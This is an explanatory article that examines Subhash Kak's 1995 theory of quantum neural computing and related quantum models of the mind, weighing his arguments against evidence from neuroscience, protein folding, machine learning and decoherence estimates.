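# Subhash Kak's quantum neural computing and quantum models of the mind

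## The 1995 proposal of quantum neural computing

Quantum neural computing is a theory of the brain that Subhash Kak, an Indian-American electrical engineer and computer scientist, proposed in 1995. According to the theory, the connections between neurons carry ordinary classical signals, but the nervous system as a whole follows quantum mechanics, the laws that physicists use to describe atoms and photons. Kak was then a professor at Louisiana State University and worked on neural networks, information theory, cryptography and quantum information. In *Active Agents, Intelligence and Quantum Computing* (2000), he wrote that he had studied the links between quantum theory and information for more than 25 years.

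### Neural networks and Hebbian learning

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of varying strength between them. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and produces an output that depends on the total. Training changes these strengths, called weights, which store what the network has learned. The simplest training rule, Hebbian learning, is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It strengthens the connection between units that fire together and weakens it between units that do not.

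In *Another Look at Quantum Neural Computing*, Kak (2009) gives the usual mathematical form of the network. A memory is a column x of values +1 and −1, one for each neuron. The weight matrix T is the sum of x xᵗ over all the memories, with zeros on the diagonal so that no neuron sends input to itself. The network stores a memory x if x = sgn(Tx), where sgn takes the sign of each entry.

Suppose a network of four neurons stores the single memory (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between two neurons is +1 if their values in the memory agree and −1 if they differ. If the network starts with the first value wrong, at (−1, −1, 1, −1), the four neurons receive totals of 3, −1, 1 and −1, and the signs of those totals restore the memory in one step. Such a network can hold about 0.15 memories per neuron, so a thousand neurons hold roughly 150. Kak's own research on these networks, which he summarised in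 *Information and Learning in Neural Systems*, dealt with recall from a fragment of a memory and with networks that learn a pattern at once instead of over many repetitions. All of these networks are classical. Every neuron has a definite value at every moment, and an ordinary computer can simulate the entire network.

### Superposition, measurement and entanglement

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be in a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two distinguishable states, such as horizontal and vertical polarisation of a photon, and the weights a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring whether the qubit is in |0⟩ or |1⟩ gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and leaves the qubit in the matching state. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the probabilities are 36% and 64%.

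The weights in a superposition can cancel, so a superposition is more than ignorance about a hidden value. An interferometer splits a photon's path in two and then rejoins the paths, and an experimenter can tune it so that one of its two detectors never fires. If something blocks one path, the cancellation stops and that detector begins to fire, even though the photons that reach it never touched the obstacle. Kak (1998), in *Quantum Information in a Distributed Apparatus*, concluded from such experiments that the photon "senses" the entire apparatus. The word is a metaphor for the fact that the probabilities at each detector depend on the whole arrangement.

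Two qubits are entangled when their joint state cannot be described as a state of the first combined with a state of the second. The standard example is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, but the two results always agree. If the experimenter varies the kind of measurement on each side, the results show correlations that no set of values fixed in advance could produce. Entanglement also explains why everyday objects do not show interference, through a process called decoherence. Air, heat and light become entangled with a large object and in effect carry off a record of its state, so its superpositions can no longer be observed.

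Kak also drew on complementarity, which the physicist Niels Bohr introduced in 1927. An experiment that shows an electron's wave behaviour rules out one that shows its particle behaviour, and a full account needs both descriptions although no single picture contains them. Bohr saw something similar in psychology, since attending to a thought changes it. In *On the Science of Consciousness in Ancient India*, Kak (1997) repeats a comparison that he credits to Bohr, in which the state of a thought at an instant corresponds to a particle's position, and the direction in which the thought is changing corresponds to the particle's momentum. The comparison is suggestive, but inspection changes many classical things too, as when a pressure gauge lets a little air out of a tyre.

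### The two papers

The longer of the two papers, "Quantum Neural Computing", fills pages 259 to 313 of volume 94 of *Advances in Imaging and Electron Physics*, a book series largely about microscopy and image processing. Kak began with the Turing test, then discussed neural network models and the binding problem, which is the question of how the brain combines colour, shape and movement, which different regions process, into one perceived object. He did not reach "indivisible phenomena" until page 293, and then covered quantum and neural computation, and structure and information.

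The shorter paper, *On quantum neural computing*, appeared in *Information Sciences* in March 1995 (volume 83, pages 143–160). Kak surveyed fast-training networks, chaotic dynamics in groups of neurons, models of attention and awareness, quantum models, and the hypothesis that microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, process information. He also discussed recent discoveries in neuroscience that he thought did not fit reductionist models, which explain the brain entirely by how its parts work.

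Kak's papers from the next five years are the best guide to the kind of discovery he meant. In 1997 he cited experiments on the timing of brain activity. Hans Kornhuber had found that a slow electrical change called the readiness potential builds up in the brain for about eight-tenths of a second before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet had found that people report some sensations as occurring about half a second before the brain activity that seems necessary for conscious awareness of them. Kak concluded that consciousness is not merely a by-product of the brain and that, because it is unified, a quantum wavefunction should describe it.

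Neither step follows. A by-product of brain activity could also occur late and be assigned an earlier time. Physicists can write a wavefunction for two independent particles, so having a wavefunction does not make something unified. If any feature of quantum theory corresponds to unity, it is entanglement, and the timing experiments give no evidence of entanglement.

The findings that Kak collected in 2000 are more varied:

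- Twins with an IQ of about sixty, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described, could not add reliably, but could name the weekday of remote dates and factor numbers into primes.
- Patients whose cortex the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated during operations reported vivid, dreamlike scenes. Stimulating the same spot again did not always bring back the same scene, and another spot could evoke it.
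- People with certain brain injuries can write but cannot read.
- In blindsight, patients who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field still reach accurately for objects there.

Kak argued from these cases that cognition is the work of many active agents, some hidden from the conscious mind, and that a single central processor of sensory data could not produce such patterns. This is plausible, and many neuroscientists with no interest in quantum theory would agree. But a classical network with many partly independent modules would also lose some abilities and keep others when one module was damaged. Kak himself reported an explanation of blindsight of this kind from the neurobiologist Semir Zeki, who proposed that conscious vision of movement needs two regions of the visual cortex to interact. Kak replied that activity elsewhere in the brain might also be essential. This leaves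 open what conscious vision requires, but it does not favour a quantum explanation.

Kak described a quantum neural computer as a system that rebuilds its own measuring apparatus. In an ordinary quantum computer, by contrast, engineers prepare qubits, apply a planned series of operations and measure the result. In his account, learning creates neural structures with which the brain "measures" the stimuli that reach it. At a higher level, the brain responds by reorganising those structures, much as a quantum system changes state in response to a measuring device. He soon developed this into a scheme of associative, reorganizational and quantum "languages" in *The Three Languages of the Brain* (Kak, 1995), a chapter dated September 1995. In 2009 he added that he had never meant that networks of neurons sustain quantum coherence. Even then, he wrote the state of such a system only in general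 form, as a weighted sum of n components, and did not identify the components with particular states of a brain, so nobody can calculate what the system should do.

### Information that does not add up

The most definite technical claim in the shorter paper is that information "is not a locally additive variable in a quantum computation". If it were locally additive, the information in a whole system would equal the sum of the information in its parts. Kak suggested that the lack of additivity could help in studying "biological information structures".

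Entropy is the usual measure. For a random variable whose outcomes have probabilities pᵢ, Claude Shannon's entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It gives the uncertainty before one learns the outcome, or equally the information one gains by learning it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A source that sends 0 a third of the time and 1 two thirds of the time, an example in *On the Physical Explanation for Quantum Computational Speedup* (2013), has about 0.92. For two variables the rule is

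H(x,y) = H(x) + H(y) − H(x:y),

where the last term is the information they share, which one must subtract to avoid counting it twice.

The quantum version of entropy, the von Neumann entropy, is zero for a system whose state is fully specified. The entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is the standard example of how this entropy is not additive. The pair's state is fully specified, so its entropy is zero, but each half alone is as random as a fair coin and has an entropy of 1 bit.

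| Pair | First half | Second half | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent fair coins | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two coins that always match | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two fully entangled qubits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Kak's claim is therefore correct, but the matching coins show that additivity also fails without any quantum physics. *Localizing quantum information* (2026) includes a proof that the entropies of two parts of a quantum system add up to that of the whole only if the parts have no correlation of any kind. The entangled pair differs from the coins because the whole has less entropy than either of its parts. This never happens with Shannon's entropy, since one cannot be less uncertain about two coins together than about one of them.

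In 1998 Kak took another approach. He argued that there is no measure of the information in a quantum state by itself, only of how much a given apparatus extracts from it. He imagined a row of devices that each rotate the polarisation of light, with a place for a horizontal filter after each one and a detector for horizontally polarised light at the end. With three rotators of 30 degrees and no filters, the light ends up vertical and the detector registers nothing. One filter in either the first or the second place lets 3/16 of the light through. Filters in both places let through 27/64, more than the two separate effects added together (24/64), so the effect of a filter depends on where the other filters are.

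This is a neat demonstration of dependence on context, but the nineteenth-century wave theory of light predicts the same intensities. Kak's classical comparison leaves out the rotators, so it lacks this dependence. He concluded that the quantum apparatus has an exponential advantage as the number of filters grows. But in the three-filter case, his quantum detector gives 1.5 bits of information about which filters are present, while the classical one gives about 1.8.

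Kak returned to the difference between parts and wholes in *Paradox of Quantum Information* (2003), this time with operations on one qubit of an entangled pair. *Information Flow in Entangled Quantum Systems* (1999) had already argued that quantum information is local. It describes each qubit by three matrices that change over time. Together, the matrices for all the qubits completely describe the system, including its entanglement, and an operation on some qubits does not change the matrices of the others. The entropies in the table are still correct, but the fact that they do not add does not by itself show that the information belongs only to the whole.

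An entangled quantum system can have less entropy than one of its parts, but recordings of neurons firing can never show this, because recorded spikes are classical data and obey Shannon's rules whatever produced them. If a researcher recorded two groups of neurons and found that their joint entropy was less than the sum of their separate entropies, that would show only that the groups are correlated, as any two connected groups will be. To find entanglement, an experimenter would have to pick out particular physical components, make several incompatible kinds of measurement on each, and compare the correlations. Kak's proposal places the quantum behaviour in the brain as a whole and does not say which components those would be.

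Paul Werbos, an engineer known for his early work on training neural networks, argued in *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind and reality?* that a system performs quantum computing only if coherence or entanglement serves some computational purpose for it. He doubted that this happens in the brain, but suggested a target for those who believe it does: a single neuron that uses molecular quantum computing as an associative memory and can therefore learn relations it otherwise could not.

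### Chrisley's quantum learning

Ron Chrisley, a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Sussex, developed a related idea in the same year, independently of Kak. *Quantum learning* (Chrisley, 1995) appeared in the proceedings of a symposium held in Finnish Lapland that August. In it, he defined quantum learning systems as quantum computers that modify themselves to improve their performance.

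In a companion paper, *Learning in Non-superpositional Quantum Neurocomputers*, Chrisley distinguished quantum computers that compute with superpositions from those that do not, and designed one of the second kind. The design builds a conventional neural network into a variation on the two-slit experiment. In that experiment, particles pass through a barrier with two openings and build up a striped pattern on a screen. The pattern depends on the arrangement of the openings, so one can train the device by adjusting that arrangement, just as one trains a neural network by adjusting its weights.

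Kak and Chrisley both drew on the physicist David Bohm, who stressed the wholeness of quantum systems and compared them to thought, and both hoped that quantum computation would help explain the mind. Chrisley based his machine on a laboratory apparatus that physicists already understood, so he could be right about the machine even if the brain is entirely classical. Kak took the nervous system itself to be the quantum system, so his theory depends on a claim about biology.

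Later work on quantum neural networks, which are machine learning models that run on quantum computers or borrow from them, is closer to Chrisley's work than to Kak's. In a dissertation reviewing the field, Jesse Garman examined four proposed models that cover a range of physical interpretations. Researchers in the field often cite Kak's 1995 paper as a starting point, but how well a quantum neural network works doesn't show whether Kak was right about the brain.

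## The case from 1996 to 2000 that brains exceed classical computers

"The Three Languages of the Brain" was Kak's next full statement of the theory, published in 1996 in the volume from a conference on learning at Radford University in Virginia. Kak recalled in 2009 that the neuroscientist Karl Pribram had gathered leading brain researchers there and invited him, as an outsider, to take a broader view. From 1996 to 2000, Kak added arguments from animal behaviour, brain surgery and quantum computing, meant to show that brains can do things that classical computers cannot.

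### The three languages

In Kak's scheme, a "language" is a way the brain responds to what it senses. The lowest is the associative language, in which Hebbian learning strengthens and weakens connections inside a single module of the brain. In the reorganizational language, whole modules change in relation to one another. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* (2005) gives an example from the sense of touch. The cortex devotes more area to fingers that receive a lot of stimulation and less to a limb that has stopped sending signals. Kak compared this to an ant colony, whose queen produces more workers of whichever caste researchers have removed.

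Kak put the quantum language at the top. In his model, each of the mind's active agents is an abstract quantum system, and a quantum field regulates the links among them. He thought this would let a person start a thought or an action instead of only reacting to a stimulus.

In 2009 Kak wrote that he grouped the languages into three only for convenience, and that experiments make the two lower ones "quite apparent", while the quantum one is much harder to establish. This is a large concession, because ordinary computers can already model the lower two. For example, in 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen described the self-organising map, a simulated sheet of neurons that gives more of its area to the inputs it receives most often, much as the cortex gives more area to fingers that are used often.

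Kak objected that a classical computer that reorganised itself would soon settle into an energy minimum, a stable state, and stop responding to its environment. That would happen if the inputs stayed the same, but when they change, the minimum moves, and a network that is still learning moves with it.

### Four arguments for a quantum brain

*Quantum computing and AI* (Kak, 1999) gave a short version of the case in a magazine for AI researchers. It listed three arguments and mentioned consciousness separately, as another motive for the research. *Active Agents*, the longer paper of 2000, added self-awareness as a fourth argument.

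Kak's philosophical argument started from the premise that the mind rests on chemistry, which rests on quantum physics. Since mathematics is a product of the mind and describes quantum physics so well, he argued, the brain's power to process information should equal that of quantum mechanics. But a system can describe another without being the same kind of system. An ordinary computer, for example, can calculate the energy levels of hydrogen. Kak also argued that quantum mechanics is universal and must therefore apply to information in the brain, but the same reasoning would apply to a laptop. By 2005 he had seen this difficulty and answered that a laptop's computations follow binary logic whatever its transistors are made of. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open the original question of which kind of logic neurons follow.

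The neurophysiological argument is based on a proposal by some researchers that microtubules, which are about 25 nanometres wide and consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, sustain quantum states large enough to matter for thought. Kak reported this proposal without adding evidence for it. It is the only one of the four arguments that involves a particular brain structure, so it is the easiest to challenge with estimates of how fast decoherence would occur there.

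**Self-awareness.** Kak compared conscious choice to quantum measurement because both pick one possibility out of many. He added that nobody had credibly explained why complex classical circuits should become aware, so it was reasonable to treat awareness as a basic feature of reality that the brain brings out by running a quantum process. The comparison is weak because a measurement gives a random result with fixed probabilities, and people do not usually think of their choices as random. And if complexity fails to explain awareness, superposition does not obviously explain it better.

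Kak's behavioural argument drew on animals, which form concepts without language. He believed that the most powerful machines could not match them. He granted that one can build non-quantum models of self-organisation, but thought that only a quantum approach fitted the various features of mental life. In the 1999 essay he went further, writing that this kind of thinking "appears to run according to a noncomputable program". This claim is much stronger than saying that brains are fast, and quantum computing does not support it.

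### Agents as quantum states

In 2000 Kak also sketched a formal model. It begins with a weighted sum of component states,

|S⟩ = Σ aᵢ|Sᵢ⟩,

with the usual rule for the probabilities. The brain's current organisation, |V⟩, is the measuring apparatus and is itself a weighted sum of possible organisations. The brain as a whole is the product |S⟩|V⟩. Kak then wrote |S⟩ a second way, as a product of the states of the separate cognitive systems, |ψ₁⟩|ψ₂⟩|ψ₃⟩ and so on.

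Kak said that these cognitive systems are entangled, and that this would explain why the brain can often estimate the output of a missing system from the others. But his formula is a product of separate states, which by definition is not entangled. Filling in for a missing system also doesn't require entanglement. For example, if two coins always match, seeing one is enough to know the other.

Like the 2009 version, this model makes no predictions, because Kak did not tie the possible organisations to physical states of the brain or give a rule for how their weights change. If two ways of wiring a circuit were in superposition, their contributions to a response could cancel, as the two paths in an interferometer can, and the response would be rarer than any mixture of the two wirings allows. Kak did not derive such an effect. He argued instead that separate classical systems oscillating in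 step at about 30 cycles a second could not explain how the brain binds its perceptions, and that synchrony must reflect "a deeper unity".

### Random numbers, matrices and speed

Kak's main argument from physics was that the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer imitates a random process by drawing random numbers, cannot effectively simulate a quantum system. The weights in a quantum state can be negative or complex, and a computer cannot make an event occur with a negative or complex probability.

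An interferometer illustrates the correct part of this argument. Each photon meets two half-silvered mirrors in succession. A program that simulates each mirror with a coin toss sends half the photons to each detector, but in a well-tuned interferometer they all reach the same one.

But a program can keep track of the weights instead of tossing coins. The photon starts with weights (1, 0) for the two paths. Each mirror multiplies them by the matrix

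(1/√2) × [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. After the first mirror the weights are about (0.71, 0.71), and after the second they are (1, 0) again, so every photon reaches the same detector. If the final weights had left some uncertainty, the program could have drawn a random number at that point, when all the probabilities are ordinary ones. Kak himself described quantum computation this way. It is "nothing more than matrix multiplication of a certain kind", he wrote a few paragraphs later in the same essay, and this "should give comfort to computer scientists".

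The difficulty is the size of the matrices. A state of n qubits has 2ⁿ weights. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A classical computer would need an absurd amount of time or memory, but given enough of both it would get the answer. Every function from whole numbers to whole numbers that a quantum computer can calculate, an ordinary one can calculate too, as Deutsch showed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the paper that founded the theory of quantum computation. Quantum computers save time on some problems and do not extend what is computable. (The postulates of quantum theory do not by themselves forbid a stranger device. One can write down an allowed operation that encodes an uncomputable function, though writing it down gives no way to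 build it.)

So if thinking really were noncomputable, a brain that was a quantum computer in Deutsch's sense could not do it either.

The speed advantage is also narrower than Kak's description suggests. He stressed that a register of n qubits holds 2ⁿ sequences at once, but acknowledged that a measurement reveals only one of them. An algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel. In one of Deutsch's examples, an investor combines two forecasts that each take a day to compute. A quantum computer could do the work of both in one day, but half the time it would give no answer. Later algorithms do much better on particular problems. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers in far fewer steps than the best classical methods then known.

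Deutsch did point out that no classical system, however fast, can imitate the correlations between measurements on two separated halves of an entangled pair. This restriction applies only when the halves cannot signal to each other. A single computer can easily produce both sets of results because it calculates them in one place. Regions of the brain exchange signals all the time, so the restriction does not apply to them.

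### Protein folding

Kak's most concrete example was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. Kak cited an estimate that a fast computer applying plausible rules would need 10¹²⁷ years to find the shape of a chain of only 100 amino acids. In nature, such a chain folds in seconds. Because quantum computing can be exponentially faster than classical computing, he suggested that protein folding might be a quantum computation.

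Numbers of this size come from assuming that a protein searches blindly for its folded shape. Karplus (1997), for instance, took 10⁷⁰ possible shapes for a chain of 100 amino acids, allowed 10⁻¹¹ seconds to try each, and arrived at about 10⁵² years. Folding would take that long if every shape except the folded one had the same energy. Biophysicists now think of the protein's energy as more like a funnel. Many partly correct folds already have lower energy than the unfolded chain, so random jostling tends to move the protein toward lower energy by any of many routes, and it doesn't have to try most of the possible shapes.

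Kak's second reason for thinking the problem beyond classical computers was that its mathematical form is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved that the folding problem is NP-complete for a simplified protein made of charges on a grid. He speculated about whether nature can solve such problems quickly and set out views on both sides. He also noted that a protein can reach its lowest-energy shape in a second without exploring all the others.

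Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, proved a similar result using the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The list 1, 3, 2, for example, divides into 3 and 1 + 2. They designed an imaginary chain with one segment for each number, which can stretch between two fixed points only if such a division exists. A fast method for predicting the shape of every possible chain would therefore solve every problem of this kind quickly. But organisms don't need chains that encode hard arithmetic problems, so the proof implies little about real proteins. Ngo and Marks wrote that it concerns algorithms, not how molecules behave, and that a fast method might still exist if it used properties peculiar to proteins.

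The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that evolution probably favours proteins that fold easily, because unpredictable folding would harm the organism. An artificial protein built to encode a hard problem would have no particular reason to fold quickly, he added. He also tested the similar folklore that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, another problem that is very hard in general. He dipped glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs but often did not with more, and the same arrangement could give different networks on different tries. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, a synthesis from the mid-1990s, says that the limits on solving NP-complete problems probably apply to both proteins and human brains.

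Even a quantum computer would be too slow for the blind search. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1994 that a quantum search that only tests candidates, without using the structure of the problem, needs about √N tests for N candidates. Fraenkel's figure of eight positions per amino acid gives 8¹⁰⁰ shapes for a chain of 100, so the search would need about 10⁴⁵ tests. At Karplus's speed, that would take more than 10²⁶ years.

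Classical computers can now predict the shapes of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a neural network that is trained on known structures and also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. On a test set of proteins whose structures had not yet been published, AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. A chain of a few hundred amino acids takes minutes on a single graphics processor. AlphaFold does not guarantee a correct answer, so it does not conflict with the proofs of Fraenkel or of Ngo and Marks. It uses just the kind of knowledge about real proteins that Ngo and Marks had in mind.

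AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure but does not show how the protein folds. The funnel picture addresses the folding process, and errors in its details would not make quantum computation more likely. But Kak's inference depended on the false premise that a classical computer could not find the folded structure.

### Split brains

The corpus callosum is a thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere then sees only the opposite half of the visual field, and in most patients only the left hemisphere can speak. (Kak wrote that the patient's right hemisphere sees through the right eye. This was true of the cats that Ronald Myers and Roger Sperry studied in 1953, because they had also cut the crossing of the optic nerves. It is not true of the human patients.)

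In one test, an experimenter flashes the word "pink" to the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient and "bottle" to the left. The patient picks a pink bottle from a group of bottles and explains that pink is a nice colour. Kak was struck that such patients never report two streams of awareness. He argued that if consciousness were simply brain activity, cutting the brain in two should have destroyed or doubled it. He concluded that "the mind remains whole although the brain has been sundered", and that some fundamental field must hold it together.

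The patient's report comes from whichever hemisphere is speaking, and that hemisphere might not know about a second awareness. Kak replied that some patients have language in both hemispheres and still show only one awareness. Later evidence gives him some support. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients. Both could report whether an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and roughly where, by answering aloud or with either hand. On the older account, their left-hand answers should have been accurate only for objects on the left, and their spoken answers only for objects on the right. But the patients could not reliably tell whether two pictures, one on each side, were the same.

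Other researchers accepted the results but disputed their meaning. Lukas Volz and colleagues, including the split-brain pioneer Michael Gazzaniga, replied in 2018 that one hemisphere can cue the other through small movements of the eyes or body, and that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Paul Corballis and colleagues pointed to connections below the cortex, which the operation leaves intact. These could carry crude information, such as that something has appeared on the left, but not enough detail to compare two pictures.

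This explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures better than Kak's field does. If a field unified the whole mind, it is hard to see why patients could locate an object on either side but not match two objects. Entanglement between the hemispheres would not help, because it could not carry a message from the right hemisphere, which had read "pink", to the left. Nothing done to one half of an entangled pair changes the probabilities of results on the other half. Researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one consciousness or two, but both sides explain the patients' behaviour with ordinary nerve signals.

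### Pigeons and machines

Kak's remaining argument was a prediction about AI. In 2000 Kak wrote that machines built on classical principles have "a fixed universe of discourse", meaning they can handle only the categories their designers gave them. Kak added that they cannot adapt flexibly to a changing world, and that "this is why they cannot match biological intelligence".

Kak's favourite evidence came from experiments on pigeons, which he described at length in 2005. Richard Herrnstein showed pigeons 80 photographs, half of which contained trees, and rewarded them for pecking at the tree pictures. The pigeons could tell which pictures had trees before they had seen the whole set. They then learned to pick out fish, so they probably had not evolved a special instinct for trees. Kak called the recognition of trees "impossible for any machine to match". Edward Wasserman trained pigeons to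 distinguish arrays of identical icons from arrays of different ones. They scored 83 percent on the icons used in training and 71 percent on icons they had never seen, which suggests that they had learned something about sameness itself.

This looked plainly wrong seven years later, in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a classical neural network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses included the correct category about 85 percent of the time. The network learned which visual features to use on its own. It needed about 1.2 million labelled pictures, while Herrnstein's pigeons needed fewer than 80, although the pigeons also had a lifetime of visual experience.

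That network had a fixed list of categories, but later ones did not. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network called CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. A user can name new categories in words, and CLIP will sort pictures into them without further training. On the same 1,000 categories, CLIP did about as well as a standard network trained on all 1.2 million labelled pictures, even though CLIP used none of those labels.

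Driving is a better test of adapting to a changing world, and Kak opened his 2005 article with the robot cars that had just completed a 175-mile desert course. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities and, by the company's own analyses, have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They still struggle with unusual scenes, so Kak was right that unfamiliar situations are hard for machines, but he was wrong to expect that classical hardware would keep machines from matching animals, and often people, at tasks like these.

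### Kak's doubts about quantum computers

Kak wrote in 1999 that quantum computers might revolutionize AI, but that no one could say whether they would "ultimately lead to conscious machines" until engineers had built them. He was less confident that they could be built. Quantum states in the laboratory lasted from a fraction of a second to a few hundred seconds. He also worried that uncertainty in the phase of the starting state could ruin an algorithm, and thought that the proposed error-correction methods relied on "very artificial and unrealistic assumptions". These doubts seem inconsistent with his quantum theory of the brain, since the brain is warm and wet and has no engineered shielding.

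Error correction spreads the information in one qubit over many. The computer repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, without reading the information itself. If a qubit has drifted slightly, the check forces it either back to its original state or into a definite error that the computer can identify and undo. Adding more physical qubits makes the protected qubit more reliable if their error rates are low enough, and less reliable otherwise.

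Google Quantum AI crossed that threshold in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Its researchers stored one protected qubit in grids of increasing size, and each increase roughly halved the error rate. In the largest grid, which used 101 physical qubits, the protected qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit did alone. In a related test on the same kind of hardware, a burst of errors struck many qubits together about once an hour, which breaks the usual assumption that errors are mostly independent. Kak was partly right about the assumptions, but they hold well enough for the method to work.

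## Objections, Kak's 2009 restatement and the wider reception

The main physical objection to quantum theories of the brain is that superpositions in warm, wet tissue decohere too fast to affect thought. Physicists have mostly directed it at a theory by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who, unlike Kak, named the structures that are supposed to do the quantum computing.

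### The microtubule theory

Penrose and Hameroff call their theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Penrose argued that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed algorithm can prove, and that human understanding must therefore be noncomputable. Kak cited Penrose in 2000 when he suggested that cognition is noncomputable. An ordinary quantum computer cannot do anything noncomputable, so Penrose proposed a change to quantum theory itself. In his account, a superposition of two arrangements of matter is also a superposition of two shapes of space-time. The superposition collapses by itself, and it collapses sooner when the two shapes differ more.

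Hameroff proposed microtubules as the location. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can take more than one shape, and in the theory many tubulin molecules enter a joint superposition of shapes. With a billion molecules, the superposition should collapse after about half a second, which is a plausible length for a conscious moment. The theory therefore works only if nothing else disturbs the superposition during that time.

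### Tegmark's estimates and the reply

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long such superpositions would last. He started with a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. The number of ions is

N = Aε₀ΔU / (qh),

where A is the uninsulated area of the membrane, ε₀ is the electric constant, ΔU is the change in voltage, q is the charge of an ion and h is the thickness of the membrane. For a typical nerve fibre, N is about a million. A neuron in superposition would therefore have a million ions both inside and outside the membrane, roughly 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to record which side an ion is on. One ion would keep its superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a million ions would keep theirs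 for about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling reversal in the tube's electrical polarisation, in a superposition of two positions. The nearest ion alone would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

In a 2002 reply, *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are not in superpositions of firing and not firing. But they objected that Orch OR places tubulin molecules in two shapes at once, rather than kinks in two places, and that the atomic nuclei in the two shapes differ in position by only about the width of a nucleus. They also replaced the kink's net charge with the weaker electrical effect of tubulin's separated positive and negative charges, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. These changes lengthened the estimated decoherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.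 To reach a tenth of a second, they also had to assume that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield bundles of microtubules.

| Superposition | Estimate | Decoherence time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s |
| Microtubule kink in two places | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ s |
| Tubulin in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |
| The same, shielded by gel and ordered water | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s |

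For comparison, a neuron takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds to fire, and speech and thought take about 10⁻² to 1 second.

Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had modelled something other than Orch OR. But about seven of the eight or nine factors of ten they added to his estimate of how long the superposition lasts come from the tiny separation between the two shapes. A tiny separation makes the superposition last longer because the two shapes have nearly the same effect on their surroundings. Those surroundings include the rest of the neuron, so it is hard to see how the difference between the shapes could affect firing without something to amplify it.

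They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula absurdly predicts faster decoherence near absolute zero. It does so because Tegmark assumed that the nearby ion has the smallest spread in position that the uncertainty principle allows at a given temperature. At body temperature, this assumption makes the superposition last longer, which favors quantum models of the mind.

Tegmark also argued more generally that even if some unknown part of the brain stayed coherent for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This counts against the idea that a conscious state is itself a lasting superposition, but it does not rule out a shielded computation that ends before its result reaches the neurons. Laboratory quantum computers work that way, and Hagan and colleagues proposed that the actin gel allows this in the brain by forming and dissolving in cycles. In *Quantum Models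 of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence but thought a quantum brain was still possible if decoherence replaced Penrose's gravitational collapse.

### Does the brain need quantum computing?

Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, went beyond physics and asked whether quantum computing would explain anything about the mind. They compared using it to explain the mind with using the chemical bonds in feathers to explain how birds fly. The bonds are real, but the shape and stiffness of the wing explain flight.

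Their evidence on timing supports this. Recording a neuron's spikes to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information they carry, because the release of chemical signals between neurons is irregular. Even the barn owl's hearing, one of the most precise systems known, is accurate only to about a microsecond. Any quantum event much shorter than this would be lost in the noise unless something amplified it.

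They also doubted that brains need the speed of quantum computing. For an input of size n, an algorithm that takes 9,000 × n⁷ steps is faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps when n is large enough, but slower for every n from 2 to 53. If the brain's problems were that small, natural selection would be unlikely to favor a fragile quantum system. The warning is useful, although nobody knows how large the brain's problems are in this sense.

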